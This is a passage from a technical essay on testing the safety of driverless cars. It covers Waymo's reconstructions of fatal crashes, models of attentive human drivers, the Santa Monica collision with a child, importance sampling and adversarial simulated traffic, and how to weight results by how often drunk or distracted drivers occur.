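In Bärgman and colleagues' simulations, the modelled driver sits in the car that has the safety system. A driverless car has no such driver, but the same model could control the car behind it. If the tested vehicle is the car in front in the example above and brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 5, the driver behind has a second longer to look up, and the share of drivers who look up too late falls from 51 to 32 percent. In nuPlan, this improvement would affect at most the comfort measure.

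### Fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

Waymo has used counterfactual simulation to test its own software. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, part of the Phoenix area where Waymo runs its taxis. Of these, 72 were usable; the rest lacked records, happened on roads that were too fast or had changed too much, or involved no suitable vehicle to replace. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who wanted the results or why.

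In each crash, the researchers identified an initiator, who made the first unexpected move, and in most cases a responder, who had to deal with it. They then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software as of February 2021. This gave 52 simulations with the Waymo car as initiator and 39 with it as responder.

If the original car was going 20 mph over the limit, a Waymo car replacing it and starting from the same place at a legal speed would arrive later and might miss the other vehicle. To avoid crediting the software for such luck, Scanlon and colleagues chose a starting point from which the Waymo car and the other road user would collide if neither reacted, and which was far enough back that the car's sensors could not yet detect the other road user. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

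When it took the initiator's role, the Waymo car avoided all 52 crashes without hard braking or steering. It stopped at red lights, waited for a proper gap before turning and stayed in its lane. This is an easy test, because the crashes began with mistakes that the software is designed not to make. As Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, automated cars may fail in ways that people don't, and a collection of human crashes can't cover those failures. The repeated reclassification in Tempe was one such failure.

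The results as responder are more informative:

| Type of crash | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rear-end | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In eleven of the intersection crashes, the other driver ran a red light, and the Waymo car avoided all eleven. In the four crashes it made less severe but didn't avoid, another driver turned left across its path at the last moment. Its impact speeds in those four were 13 to 35 mph, compared with 39 to 51 mph for the original drivers. In the three unchanged crashes, another driver hit it from behind.

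Scanlon and colleagues do not report how many of the people in these crashes were drunk, tired or distracted. If the national figure that Kalra and Paddock cite applied to Chandler, alcohol would have been involved in about 30 of the 72 crashes. The study therefore probably tested Waymo's software against many impaired people, but it gives no separate result for them.

The test used these people's actual paths and speeds, including any effects of impairment or distraction, whereas HDSim's drunk driver was invented. But, as in log replay, the other party can't react to the Waymo car, even if that person braked or swerved in the real crash. The other vehicle in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) can't react either. Scanlon and colleagues call the assumption generally conservative, because real drivers often try to avoid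 an imminent collision. It can also make a test too easy, because a car that swerves left will never meet a driver who wakes up and swerves the same way.

The reconstructions also leave out most of the surrounding traffic, which police reports seldom describe. A parked van or a queue of cars might have hidden the other party from the Waymo car's sensors.

The 82 percent compares the software only with responders who were in fatal crashes, not with human drivers in general, because only fatal crashes qualified for the study. Drivers who met a similar red-light runner and braked in time are missing from the records. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that some of the original responders may have been distracted, so part of the software's advantage may be over people who weren't looking.

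They also warn that judging the software by these crashes alone would risk overfitting its design to them. Waymo reduces this risk by adding such crashes to a larger collection of thousands of test scenes, but a team that tunes its software on the whole collection could still overfit to the fixed paths in it.

### An attentive driver in the same crashes

For a fairer comparison, Waymo's researchers put a model of an attentive driver into simulations of some of the Chandler crashes. The model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), estimates when such a driver would react to a threat and what evasive action they would take. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues published the results in April 2026 in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*.

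In the 16 conflicts compared, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the NIEON model prevented 10. The software removed 93 percent of the risk of serious injury, and the model removed 84 percent. Any sober driver who was watching the road would therefore have provided most of the benefit. The software prevented only two more crashes than the model, too few to establish much.

The comparison covers only 16 of the 39 crashes. It leaves out the three rear-end crashes and the 20 that the Waymo car, as responder, avoided in the 2021 study without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing gradually. NIEON can't be used to estimate how a person would have fared in those 20, because it copies the tested vehicle's driving up to the moment of conflict, as Scanlon and colleagues explain, and so compares only reactions. If the tested vehicle approaches a junction too fast, the modelled human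 does too.

### The Reference Driver

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor, the Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that living things act to avoid surprise, meaning observations they neither expect nor want. For a driver, the prospect of a collision is a very large surprise.

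The model repeats a cycle:

1. It observes how large the other vehicle appears and how quickly that size is growing. For a vehicle of width $W$ at distance $d$ with closing speed $\Delta v$, the growth is roughly $W\,\Delta v/d^2$. At twice the distance it is a quarter as fast, and below a threshold the model doesn't notice it at all.
2. It imagines many paths that the other vehicle might take. It favours paths that obey traffic rules, but relaxes this once the other driver has broken one.
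3. It works out how bad its current plan now looks. This is the surprise $s_t$, and it adds up over time: $E_{t+1} = E_t + \lambda s_t$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the model becomes alarmed.
4. While $E$ is below a threshold, the model keeps its plan and extends it by one step. When $E$ reaches the threshold, it considers a limited number of new plans and picks the best it finds.

The score for a plan is its expected free energy. In simplified form,

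$$\text{expected free energy} = -(\text{pragmatic value} + \text{epistemic value})$$

and the model looks for the lowest. Pragmatic value is high if the driver expects to avoid a collision, keep a safe margin, stay in lane, maintain speed and not brake or steer harshly. Epistemic value is high if the plan would reveal something useful, such as what lies behind a parked van.

In one simulation, two cars travel at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, and the front one brakes hard. The modelled driver of the rear car takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to respond, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, so the car starts slowing after 1.4 seconds. A driver simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) would have reacted at once.

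### How well it matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three situations. In the first, a car ahead braked, and the model took longer to respond when the gap between the cars was larger, much as an analysis of earlier experiments had found for people. In the second, an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane, as in a British driving-simulator study. In the third, taken from a Canadian simulator study, a car turned right on red without giving way.

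The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to fit the first two situations, then kept them for the third, where the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. This is good evidence that the model captures something general about attentive drivers, although the human data came from only 26 people in each version of the scene.

The model also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver at a shallow angle, most people in the British study crashed, and the model crashed in 82 percent of its runs. It could not predict whether the other car would turn back, and it evaluated too few plans to find a good way to avoid the collision. ADAPT, a model trained on recorded driving, did not behave much like people in the same scene. Schumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the shortage of dangerous situations in its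 training data.

Waymo (2026) presents the Reference Driver as a benchmark for what a careful and competent person would do, a standard that also has a legal meaning. But Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to ordinary participants, and small changes to it can change the benchmark a lot. When the model evaluated ten times as many plans, its collision rate in the head-on scene fell from 82 to 52 percent. Driving software that crashed in 60 percent of runs would therefore do better than the benchmark only if it were compared with the first version.

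Another version of the modelled driver predicted the oncoming car's path with no uncertainty, and it avoided every collision in that scene. Schumann and colleagues point out that this worked only because the other car kept going. If that car had turned back into its own lane, an early swerve could have caused a crash. A test in which the other car follows a fixed path thus rewards overconfidence, and driving software tuned on such tests could become overconfident too.

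The Reference Driver is a standard for judging the tested vehicle and doesn't represent the distracted or drunk people whom that vehicle will meet. In the harder version of the Canadian scene, about a tenth of the participants crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model includes nothing like this. A developer could use the model to control the surrounding traffic, and its drivers would hesitate and misjudge, but they would all be watching the road. An earlier model that it builds on represents drivers who divide their attention between the road and another task, so adding glances away from the road seems feasible.

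The published version also assumes that other road users don't react to it, and Schumann and colleagues tested it with only one other vehicle at a time. It needs further work before it can properly perceive a pedestrian crossing from the side.

### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a queued car and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

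Five days later, Waymo published its own comparison in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). It said that its car had braked to under 6 mph before the impact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its "peer-reviewed model". Waymo said the difference demonstrated its software's "material safety benefit".

Koopman, who had also criticised Cruise, objected to the comparison in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, arguing that models like NIEON do not account for whether the driver should have been more cautious before the child came into view. Drivers should expect children to appear between cars at school drop-off, so a careful driver would already have slowed down. He told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

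Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on this. If a driver approaches at speed $v$, takes time $\tau$ to react and then brakes at rate $a$, the speed at impact is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(D - v\tau)}$$

where $D$ is the distance at which the child comes into view. Waymo's statement doesn't give $D$. But if we assume a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², Waymo's figures for the modelled human imply about 8.9 metres. The same human would then do as follows at other speeds:

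| Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 8 mph |
| 14 mph | 3 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time |

A person with ordinary reactions who approached 3 mph more slowly than the Waymo car would have hit the girl more gently than it did, or missed her. The approach speed at which the person would have hit her just as hard as the car did only varies between about 14 and 15 mph for assumed reaction times of 0.7 and 1.5 seconds. Waymo's conclusion therefore depends on giving the modelled human the same approach speed as its own car.

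This doesn't show that the Waymo car was careless. It was driving well below the speed limit, but it had turned from a stop sign shortly before, so its low speed may not reflect deliberate caution. Judging whether it was careless would require measuring how fast careful drivers pass a queue of cars outside a school. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution".

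Waymo says that the Reference Driver, unlike earlier models, can represent how a competent driver anticipates and avoids risks, an ability the Santa Monica comparison lacked. But the three situations in which Schumann and colleagues compared it with people all begin with a sudden conflict. They also say it needs more work to handle several road users hidden behind obstacles. The Reference Driver can't settle the argument either until someone compares its approach speeds with those of real drivers near schools.

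### The record of real miles

Counting real crashes avoids the need to choose a model of the human driver. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than human drivers would have been, or 82 percent fewer. These two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, against an expected 1,026. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95 percent rarer. A peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

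This is stronger evidence than any of the simulations for the places and period it covers. The Waymo cars met drunk, tired and distracted people in the proportions found on those streets, so nobody had to estimate exposure weights, and those people could react to the cars. The human comparison crash rate is still an estimate, but its errors would have to be very large to explain an 82 percent reduction.

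Objections to relying on this record concern the conditions it doesn't cover. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. The company's comparison covers surface streets, so it provides little evidence about motorways. People in a new city may also drink, cross the road or use their phones differently.

Each new software version also starts with no miles. At Waymo's present rate, 10 million miles would normally bring about seven injury crashes. A version twice as dangerous would cause about fourteen, and at 50 million miles a quarter the company could begin to notice the difference within three weeks. Detecting a rise in deaths would take far longer. In either case the developer would learn of the problem only after people had been hurt, so it needs simulation to judge a new version before release. Waymo describes its crash record as "retrospective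 validation", separate from the methods it uses to decide whether its software is ready.

An overall crash rate can also hide a weakness in an uncommon situation. Koopman cites data suggesting that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at dealing with stopped school buses. If one mile in ten thousand involved a stopped school bus, a tenfold crash rate on those miles would raise the overall rate by only about 0.1 percent.

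## Sampling rare behaviour and weighting it by how often it occurs

Waymo's crash record is an average over the people its cars happened to meet. For a new software version with no road miles, a developer has to build that average in simulation by testing the version against each behaviour type and weighting the results by how often the type occurs. This takes a great many simulated encounters, because dangerous drivers are rare and most encounters with them end safely. The developer also has to piece together these exposure weights from surveys, phone data and other sources.

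### Two systems and four types of driver

Suppose a developer has to choose between two driving systems, A and B. All the numbers in this example are made up.

| Type of driver met | Share of encounters | A: crashes per million | B: crashes per million | Added to A's average | Added to B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90% | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Distracted | 8% | 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
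| Aggressive | 1.5% | 40 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Impaired | 0.5% | 400 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| All encounters | 100% | | | 4.3 | 3.0 |

A does better in a test with only attentive drivers, with 1 crash per million encounters against B's 2. But B has the lower weighted average, at 3.0 against 4.3. Impaired drivers make up one encounter in 200 but account for nearly half of A's crashes. Attentive drivers are involved in 60 percent of B's crashes, so its developers should probably work on ordinary traffic next.

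The developer doesn't need to know the impaired share exactly. Let $w$ be that share, and suppose that impaired drivers replace attentive ones or the reverse. The averages per million encounters are then

$$F_A = 2.305 + 399w, \qquad F_B = 2.51 + 98w$$

They are equal when $w = 0.205/301$, or about 0.07 percent. B is better unless impaired drivers are at least seven times rarer than the developer assumed.

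### Drawing impaired drivers more often

In a million simulated encounters at these shares, A meets 5,000 impaired drivers and crashes with about 2 of them. By chance the count could easily be 0 or 5. With importance sampling, the developer might instead draw an impaired driver in 25 percent of runs. A then meets 250,000 impaired drivers and has about 100 crashes with them. Each of these runs gets a weight of 0.005/0.25, or 0.02, so the 100 crashes count as 2. The expected result is the same, but the typical random error falls from about 70 percent to 10 percent.

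In general, if $P(x)$ is the probability of a run $x$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate over $n$ runs is

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(x_i)\,I(x_i), \qquad W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $I$ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated tests, as long as $q(x)$ is above zero for every run that could happen in normal traffic and end in a crash.

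Oversampling impaired drivers improves the estimate of A's overall crash rate much less. The other three types now share 75 percent of the runs instead of 99.5 percent, so they produce fewer crashes, and the error in the overall rate falls only from 48 to 41 percent. Even the best division of runs among the four types, with about 7 percent going to impaired drivers, would cut the number of runs needed by little more than half. Larger reductions require choosing what happens within an encounter, because even an impaired driver does nothing dangerous most of the time.

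### Searching for dangerous runs

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to make dangerous encounters more common without deciding in advance what they should be. They simulated 2 kilometres of a Californian motorway with the tested vehicle and five other cars. A model trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other cars. The researchers trained several versions of this model and used the differences among them to define a range of plausible drivers. These drivers, together with the usual spread of starting positions and speeds, form what the researchers call the base distribution, which corresponds to $P$ above.

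Their search, the cross-entropy method, works in rounds:

1. It simulates up to 5,000 runs and records how close each came to a collision, measured in seconds.
2. It keeps the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 1 percent.
3. It shifts the starting positions, speeds and driver settings towards those in the dangerous runs.
4. After up to 100 rounds, it draws a final set of runs from the shifted distribution and weights each by $P/q$.

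The search learned to box in the tested vehicle and to speed up the cars behind it by 20 percent. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. For one very rare event, 100,000 ordinary runs and 100,000 weighted runs both gave a probability of 20 in a million, but the standard error fell from 14 in a million with ordinary runs to 9 in a million with weighted runs.

This gain is useful but far too small to replace hundreds of millions of miles. One obstacle was that the search changed about 500 variables at once. Changing that many can make the weights numerically unstable, so O'Kelly and colleagues had to keep the search close to the base distribution.

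### The Michigan test environment

Feng, Yan and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) that adding occasional hostile manoeuvres to otherwise normal traffic greatly reduces the miles a test needs. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when those manoeuvres should happen.

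Every tenth of a second, the environment goes through these steps:

1. Each simulated driver has a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres, which are a lane change to either side and 31 levels of braking or acceleration. The probabilities come from recordings of real driving.
2. For each nearby car, the environment estimates how likely that car is to make a manoeuvre that leads to a crash with the tested vehicle.
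3. If no car could cause a crash within about a second, all of them draw their manoeuvres from the normal probabilities.
4. Otherwise, the environment selects the most dangerous car, and the network sets the probability that it makes its dangerous manoeuvre. The car's other manoeuvres keep their usual proportions, and all other cars drive normally.
5. The environment multiplies the weight of the run by the normal probability of the selected car's manoeuvre, divided by the probability it had in the test.

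Suppose a driver in the next lane would cut in at this moment once in 10,000 times, and the network raises this to once in 100. If the driver cuts in, the environment multiplies the run's weight by 0.01; otherwise, by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. All other moments leave the weight unchanged, so even after a long drive it depends on only a few such ratios.

### How the network learns which moments to use

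The network trains by trial and error. It gets a reward of zero for a run without a crash. For a run with one, the reward is

$$r = -\,W_{\text{network}} \times W_{\text{training}}$$

The first factor is the run's weight under the network's current probabilities, and the second is its weight under the probabilities that produced the training run. A crash with a large weight makes the estimated crash rate jump, because it represents many similar crashes that did not appear in the test. The network can reduce the penalty by making such crashes more likely in the test, which lowers their weights and makes the estimate more stable.

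Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because at almost every moment nothing the other drivers do could cause a crash. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined up the rest, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. On simulated highways, this removed at least 99.7 percent of the steps. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the full data made no progress.

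When the network generated training runs with its own current probabilities, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate, which would make a tested vehicle look too safe. If the training runs never include a manoeuvre that would cause a crash, the network can't learn from that crash. It can also lower its penalties by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. The researchers therefore generated all the training runs with a fixed 1 percent probability of the dangerous manoeuvre.

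### Speed-ups in simulation and on test tracks

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate a crash rate to within 30 percent.

| Test | Normal traffic | Michigan environment | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
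| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the tested vehicle crashed about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After weighting, the rate of each type of crash and the distribution of impact speeds agreed with those from 234 million ordinary simulations. This agreement is strong evidence that the weights work as intended.

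In the track tests, a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on an empty track among virtual cars. It received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the tests didn't cover its ability to detect other vehicles. Even with the speed-up, the full traffic model would have required around 10,000 laps, so Feng and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that combined a randomised version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with a simple rule for changing lanes. The hundred-thousandfold speed-up applies to this IDM-like traffic, while the speed-up with drivers modelled on recordings was closer to a thousandfold.

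Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their results agree on average with those from their simulated normal traffic. Running more weighted tests cannot show whether that traffic resembles real traffic. If none of the simulated drivers ever falls asleep, the method will give a precise crash rate that leaves out crashes involving sleeping drivers.

### Simulated drivers who overlook a car

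Later work by the same group has focused on making normal simulated traffic crash the way real traffic does. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, a learned traffic model closely matched the crash rate of a real roundabout, with 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres compared with the actual 1.21. *TeraSim* (2025) describes an open-source simulator that applies the Michigan method to whole drives, so that one unlikely event can follow another.

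*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) added explicit human error to simulated drivers. At each step, a driver has a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while, which can lead it to cut in dangerously or run a red light. This is closer to real distraction than GIGAFLOW's version, in which a driver loses sight of every vehicle at once.

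The error model starts from research on what causes crashes, which attributes 41 percent to failures of recognition, 33 percent to bad decisions, 11 percent to poor control of the car and 7 percent to sleep. The researchers then adjust the probability of each error until the simulated crashes match real ones. If $R_k$ is the real rate of crash type $k$, $A_{ki}$ is how much error $i$ contributes to it in the simulation, and $I_i$ is the factor by which they change the probability of that error, they minimise

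$$\sum_k \Big|\sum_i A_{ki} I_i - R_k\Big|, \qquad 0.5 < I_i < 2$$

and repeat the process with the new probabilities.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.93 crashes per million miles among the simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The two rates agree partly because the researchers tuned the simulated drivers' errors to fit crash statistics. Different errors could also produce the same crash rate. Drivers who often look away for one second might crash into one another as often as drivers who rarely look away for five seconds, but a tested vehicle that brakes gently would be much safer among the first group.

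In this traffic, the latest version of Autoware crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, a thousand times the human rate, even though it received the exact position of every object. One reason was that Autoware didn't slow down for drivers who forced their way into a roundabout when it had right of way. The test also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a small roundabout after another car edged in. Autoware's developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

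### Where exposure weights come from

The most direct data on drivers' phone use come from roadside observation. NHTSA observers look into cars stopped at signs and traffic lights between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026) reports that 4.5 percent of drivers were visibly handling a device, up from 3.0 percent a year earlier, and another 1.9 percent were holding a phone to their ear. Among drivers aged 16 to 24, 8.7 percent were handling a device, compared with 1.2 percent of those aged 70 or more. Some of these drivers probably picked up the phone because they had stopped, so the rate may be lower in moving cars.

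Alcohol is harder to observe, so surveys rely on breath tests. *2013–2014 National Roadside Study of Alcohol and Drug Use by Drivers* describes a random sample of drivers at 300 locations, most of them on weekend nights. As quoted by Drug War Facts, the survey found that 8.3 percent of weekend-night drivers had some alcohol in their system, and 1.5 percent had at least 0.8 grams per litre, the level at which NHTSA counts a driver as impaired. The share over the whole week is presumably lower, and the figures are more than a decade old.

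Phone telematics covers far more driving. Insurers offer lower premiums to drivers who install apps that use a phone's sensors to record speed, braking and screen use. Automotive Fleet reported that screen use peaks at about 8 p.m., at 2 minutes 36 seconds per hour of driving (4.3 percent). But drivers who choose to install these apps may drive more carefully than those who don't.

For 2024, telematics data in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Distracted driving fell 8.6% in 2024, preventing an estimated 105,000 crashes* show a fall in phone distraction, while NHTSA's observers found that the share of drivers handling a device had risen by half. The two sources cover different drivers at different times of day, so both may be right, but a developer who needs one weight for distraction can't tell from them whether it should have gone up or down.

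Naturalistic driving studies, which record volunteers in their own cars, are the best source of data on how long drivers look away from the road and what is happening around them when they do. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, draw test cases from the largest of these studies, choosing some to represent ordinary driving and others to cover high-risk situations. Volunteers who know a camera is recording them probably drive drunk too rarely for such studies to provide a reliable weight for drunk driving.

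All of these sources describe drivers. A developer would need separate counts of pedestrians who are drunk or looking at a phone, taken where people cross the road.

### Why crash records give the wrong shares

Crash records cover the whole country and every hour of the day, which makes them tempting as a source of weights. But a behaviour type's share of crashes depends on its danger as well as on how common it is:

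$$\text{share of crashes}_b = \frac{w_b\,F(\pi \mid b)}{\sum_c w_c\,F(\pi \mid c)}$$

In the example above, impaired drivers are involved in 47 percent of A's crashes and 17 percent of B's, although both systems meet them equally often. If the developer used 47 percent as the exposure weight, A's average would be about 190 crashes per million encounters, more than forty times the correct figure.

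Real data show the same difference. NHTSA's *State Alcohol-Impaired-Driving Estimates* reports that 20 percent of drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 were impaired. In the roadside survey, 1.5 percent of drivers on weekend nights were impaired. If that share held at all hours, an impaired driver would be about 16 times as likely as another driver to be in a fatal crash. The true ratio is probably higher, because the share across the whole week is probably lower.

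Crash records also undercount distraction, because the police often miss it. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) reports distraction in 12 percent of police-reported crashes, but cites an estimate of 29 percent for all crashes in 2019, based on naturalistic driving. Some police forms have no box for distraction, and a driver can put the phone away before an officer arrives. Cox, Teoh and MacInnis (2026), in *Undercounting of cellphone use in police crash reports*, linked nearly 17,000 police-reported crashes to telematics records to measure how much phone use the police miss.

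### Weights that change with the hour and the place

A single set of weights can't be right everywhere, because rates of distraction and drunk driving vary with place and time. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that drivers in Ohio tapped their phones 7 percent less than the American average in 2025. Cambridge Mobile Telematics (2026), which supplied that data, found that distraction rose by 35 percent during the Boston Marathon. The National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports that about 69 percent of alcohol-impaired crashes happen at night. A robotaxi that operates outside bars at closing time will meet many more drunk drivers than a commuter's car.

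The developer can deal with this without simulating anything again. Once the tests have produced a crash rate for each type, it takes only a moment to apply other weights. These are the averages for systems A and B when only the impaired share changes:

| Impaired share | A: crashes per million | B: crashes per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.05% | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| 0.5% | 4.3 | 3.0 |
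| 1.5% | 8.3 | 4.0 |

If impaired drivers are extremely rare, B has at most 0.2 more crashes per million than A. At the weekend-night share of 1.5 percent, A has 4.3 more than B. A developer who is unsure of the share should therefore choose B. Uncertainty about the share matters more when the two systems have similar results for the rare types, or when a regulator wants to know whether the average is below a fixed limit.

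Errors in the simulated drivers also matter, but they may not change which system is chosen. If the simulated impaired drivers are too dangerous and inflate both systems' crash rates by the same factor, that factor would have to exceed 7.5 before A became the better system. But if the simulated drivers often make a mistake that only A handles badly and that real drunk drivers rarely make, a much smaller error could reverse the ranking.

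Behaviour types also overlap. IIHS's *Drivers use their cellphones more when speeding, telematics data show* bases this finding on nearly 600,000 trips. A developer who multiplied the share of drivers on the phone by the share who speed would therefore underestimate how many do both. The combination needs its own weight, based on a direct measurement of how often it occurs.

### Behaviour that nobody modelled

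Any behaviour missing from the simulator has a weight of zero, however dangerous it is. This is the most serious objection to marginalising, because the result doesn't show that anything is missing. Suppose the simulator leaves out a behaviour that occurs in one encounter in 100,000, and system A crashes in half of those encounters. That adds 5 crashes per million encounters, more than A's entire average of 4.3.

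O'Kelly and colleagues reply that their search can still find dangerous situations when the base distribution is inaccurate. This is true of situations that the simulator can produce but assigns the wrong probability. The search can't find a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road if every simulated pedestrian walks straight on. The *Nature* study modelled only vehicles, so it could not have produced a crash like the one in Tempe, however its simulations were weighted.

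A behaviour can also be in the model and still be sampled too rarely. To decide which moments are dangerous, Liu and colleagues use a model of a human driver as a stand-in for the tested vehicle. If the software fails where a human wouldn't, for example by stopping for no reason in front of ordinary traffic, the environment may not classify the moment as dangerous and may leave the probabilities of the other cars' actions unchanged. The estimate remains unbiased, but such crashes appear only at their natural rate, so a short test will usually contain none of them and underestimate the crash rate.

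A developer can assign the unknown behaviour a share of encounters and a pessimistic crash rate, but both numbers would be guesses. Comparing the simulator with new recordings gives better evidence. If 20 of 10,000 recorded encounters include behaviour the simulator can't produce, the average leaves out about 0.2 percent of real encounters, and the developer has 20 examples to add.

### Crashes that no car could avoid

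Hostile simulated drivers can cause crashes that provide no information about the tested vehicle, so a raw count of such crashes would be useless as a measure of safety. When Feng and colleagues trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible, without requiring realistic traffic, it learned to surround the tested vehicle with three cars at once.

Weighting largely solves this for an estimated crash rate. If three drivers almost never trap a car in this way on real roads, the crash gets a weight close to zero. Unavoidable crashes that happen on real roads belong in the total, and they add about the same amount for every system. If they added 10 per million to both systems in the example, the totals would be 14.3 for A and 13.0 for B, so B would still be better, but by a smaller proportion.

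O'Kelly and colleagues prefer this to assigning blame. They give the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that was correct depends on whom it endangered, and no list of rules will cover every such case.

A pass-or-fail test is different, because one impossible case would fail every car. Liu and colleagues run such a test alongside their crash-rate estimate, and they remove cases in which a collision is unavoidable. For cut-ins, they took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic, ranked each test case by how hard the tested vehicle would have to brake, and excluded those that required harder braking than any human driver in the recordings had managed. Autoware passed the tests for 6 of 14 skills. It did worst with pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, colliding in 79 percent of runs. A Tesla passed all ten cases on a real track, including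 some with a child-sized dummy crossing the road.

This rule makes the test fair, but the test measures only how the vehicle reacts. Each case begins when the other car starts to move over, at a set distance and relative speed. A vehicle that would normally have dropped back out of the other driver's blind spot gets no credit for it, just as the modelled human in Waymo's Santa Monica comparison got no credit for approaching the school more slowly. Simulating whole drives can give credit for that kind of caution, so the crash-rate estimate should keep the cases that the pass-or-fail test removes.

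Even in whole drives, it can be hard to tell whether a crash was avoidable. In one track test by Liu and colleagues, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Autoware car slowed down but still hit it. The researchers think a more cautious car would have avoided the crash. They could check by running a careful reference driver through the same scene many times, starting well before the conflict, and reporting how often it crashes.

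### What an average hides

B has the better average, but it still crashes with impaired drivers 50 times as often as with attentive ones. An average can also improve while one group's risk gets worse. Suppose a software update halves B's crashes with attentive drivers, from 2 to 1 per million, and doubles those with impaired drivers, from 100 to 200. The average falls from 3.0 to 2.6, but B is now more dangerous for anyone who shares the road with drunk drivers late at night.

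Developers should therefore report results for each behaviour type alongside the average. This also lets a city or an insurer apply its own weights. A regulator could set a limit for each type, such as a crash rate no higher than that of a careful human driver who meets the same road users. Liu and colleagues break their results down by crash type and impact speed, but not by the kind of human error that led to the crash, although their simulator must have recorded it.

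Reporting crash rates separately for each driver type takes more simulation. Estimating a rate to within 30 percent at 90 percent confidence takes about 30 crashes. For B that means 300,000 ordinary runs with impaired drivers but 15 million with attentive ones, because crashes with attentive drivers are the rarest. Choosing dangerous moments, as the Michigan environment does, therefore helps most with attentive drivers.

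Test results need a separate column for impact speed, because a hundred crashes at walking pace and a hundred at 40 mph give the same crash rate. Drunk or sleeping drivers, who may not brake at all, probably cause more of the fast ones.

### Holding back some behaviour types

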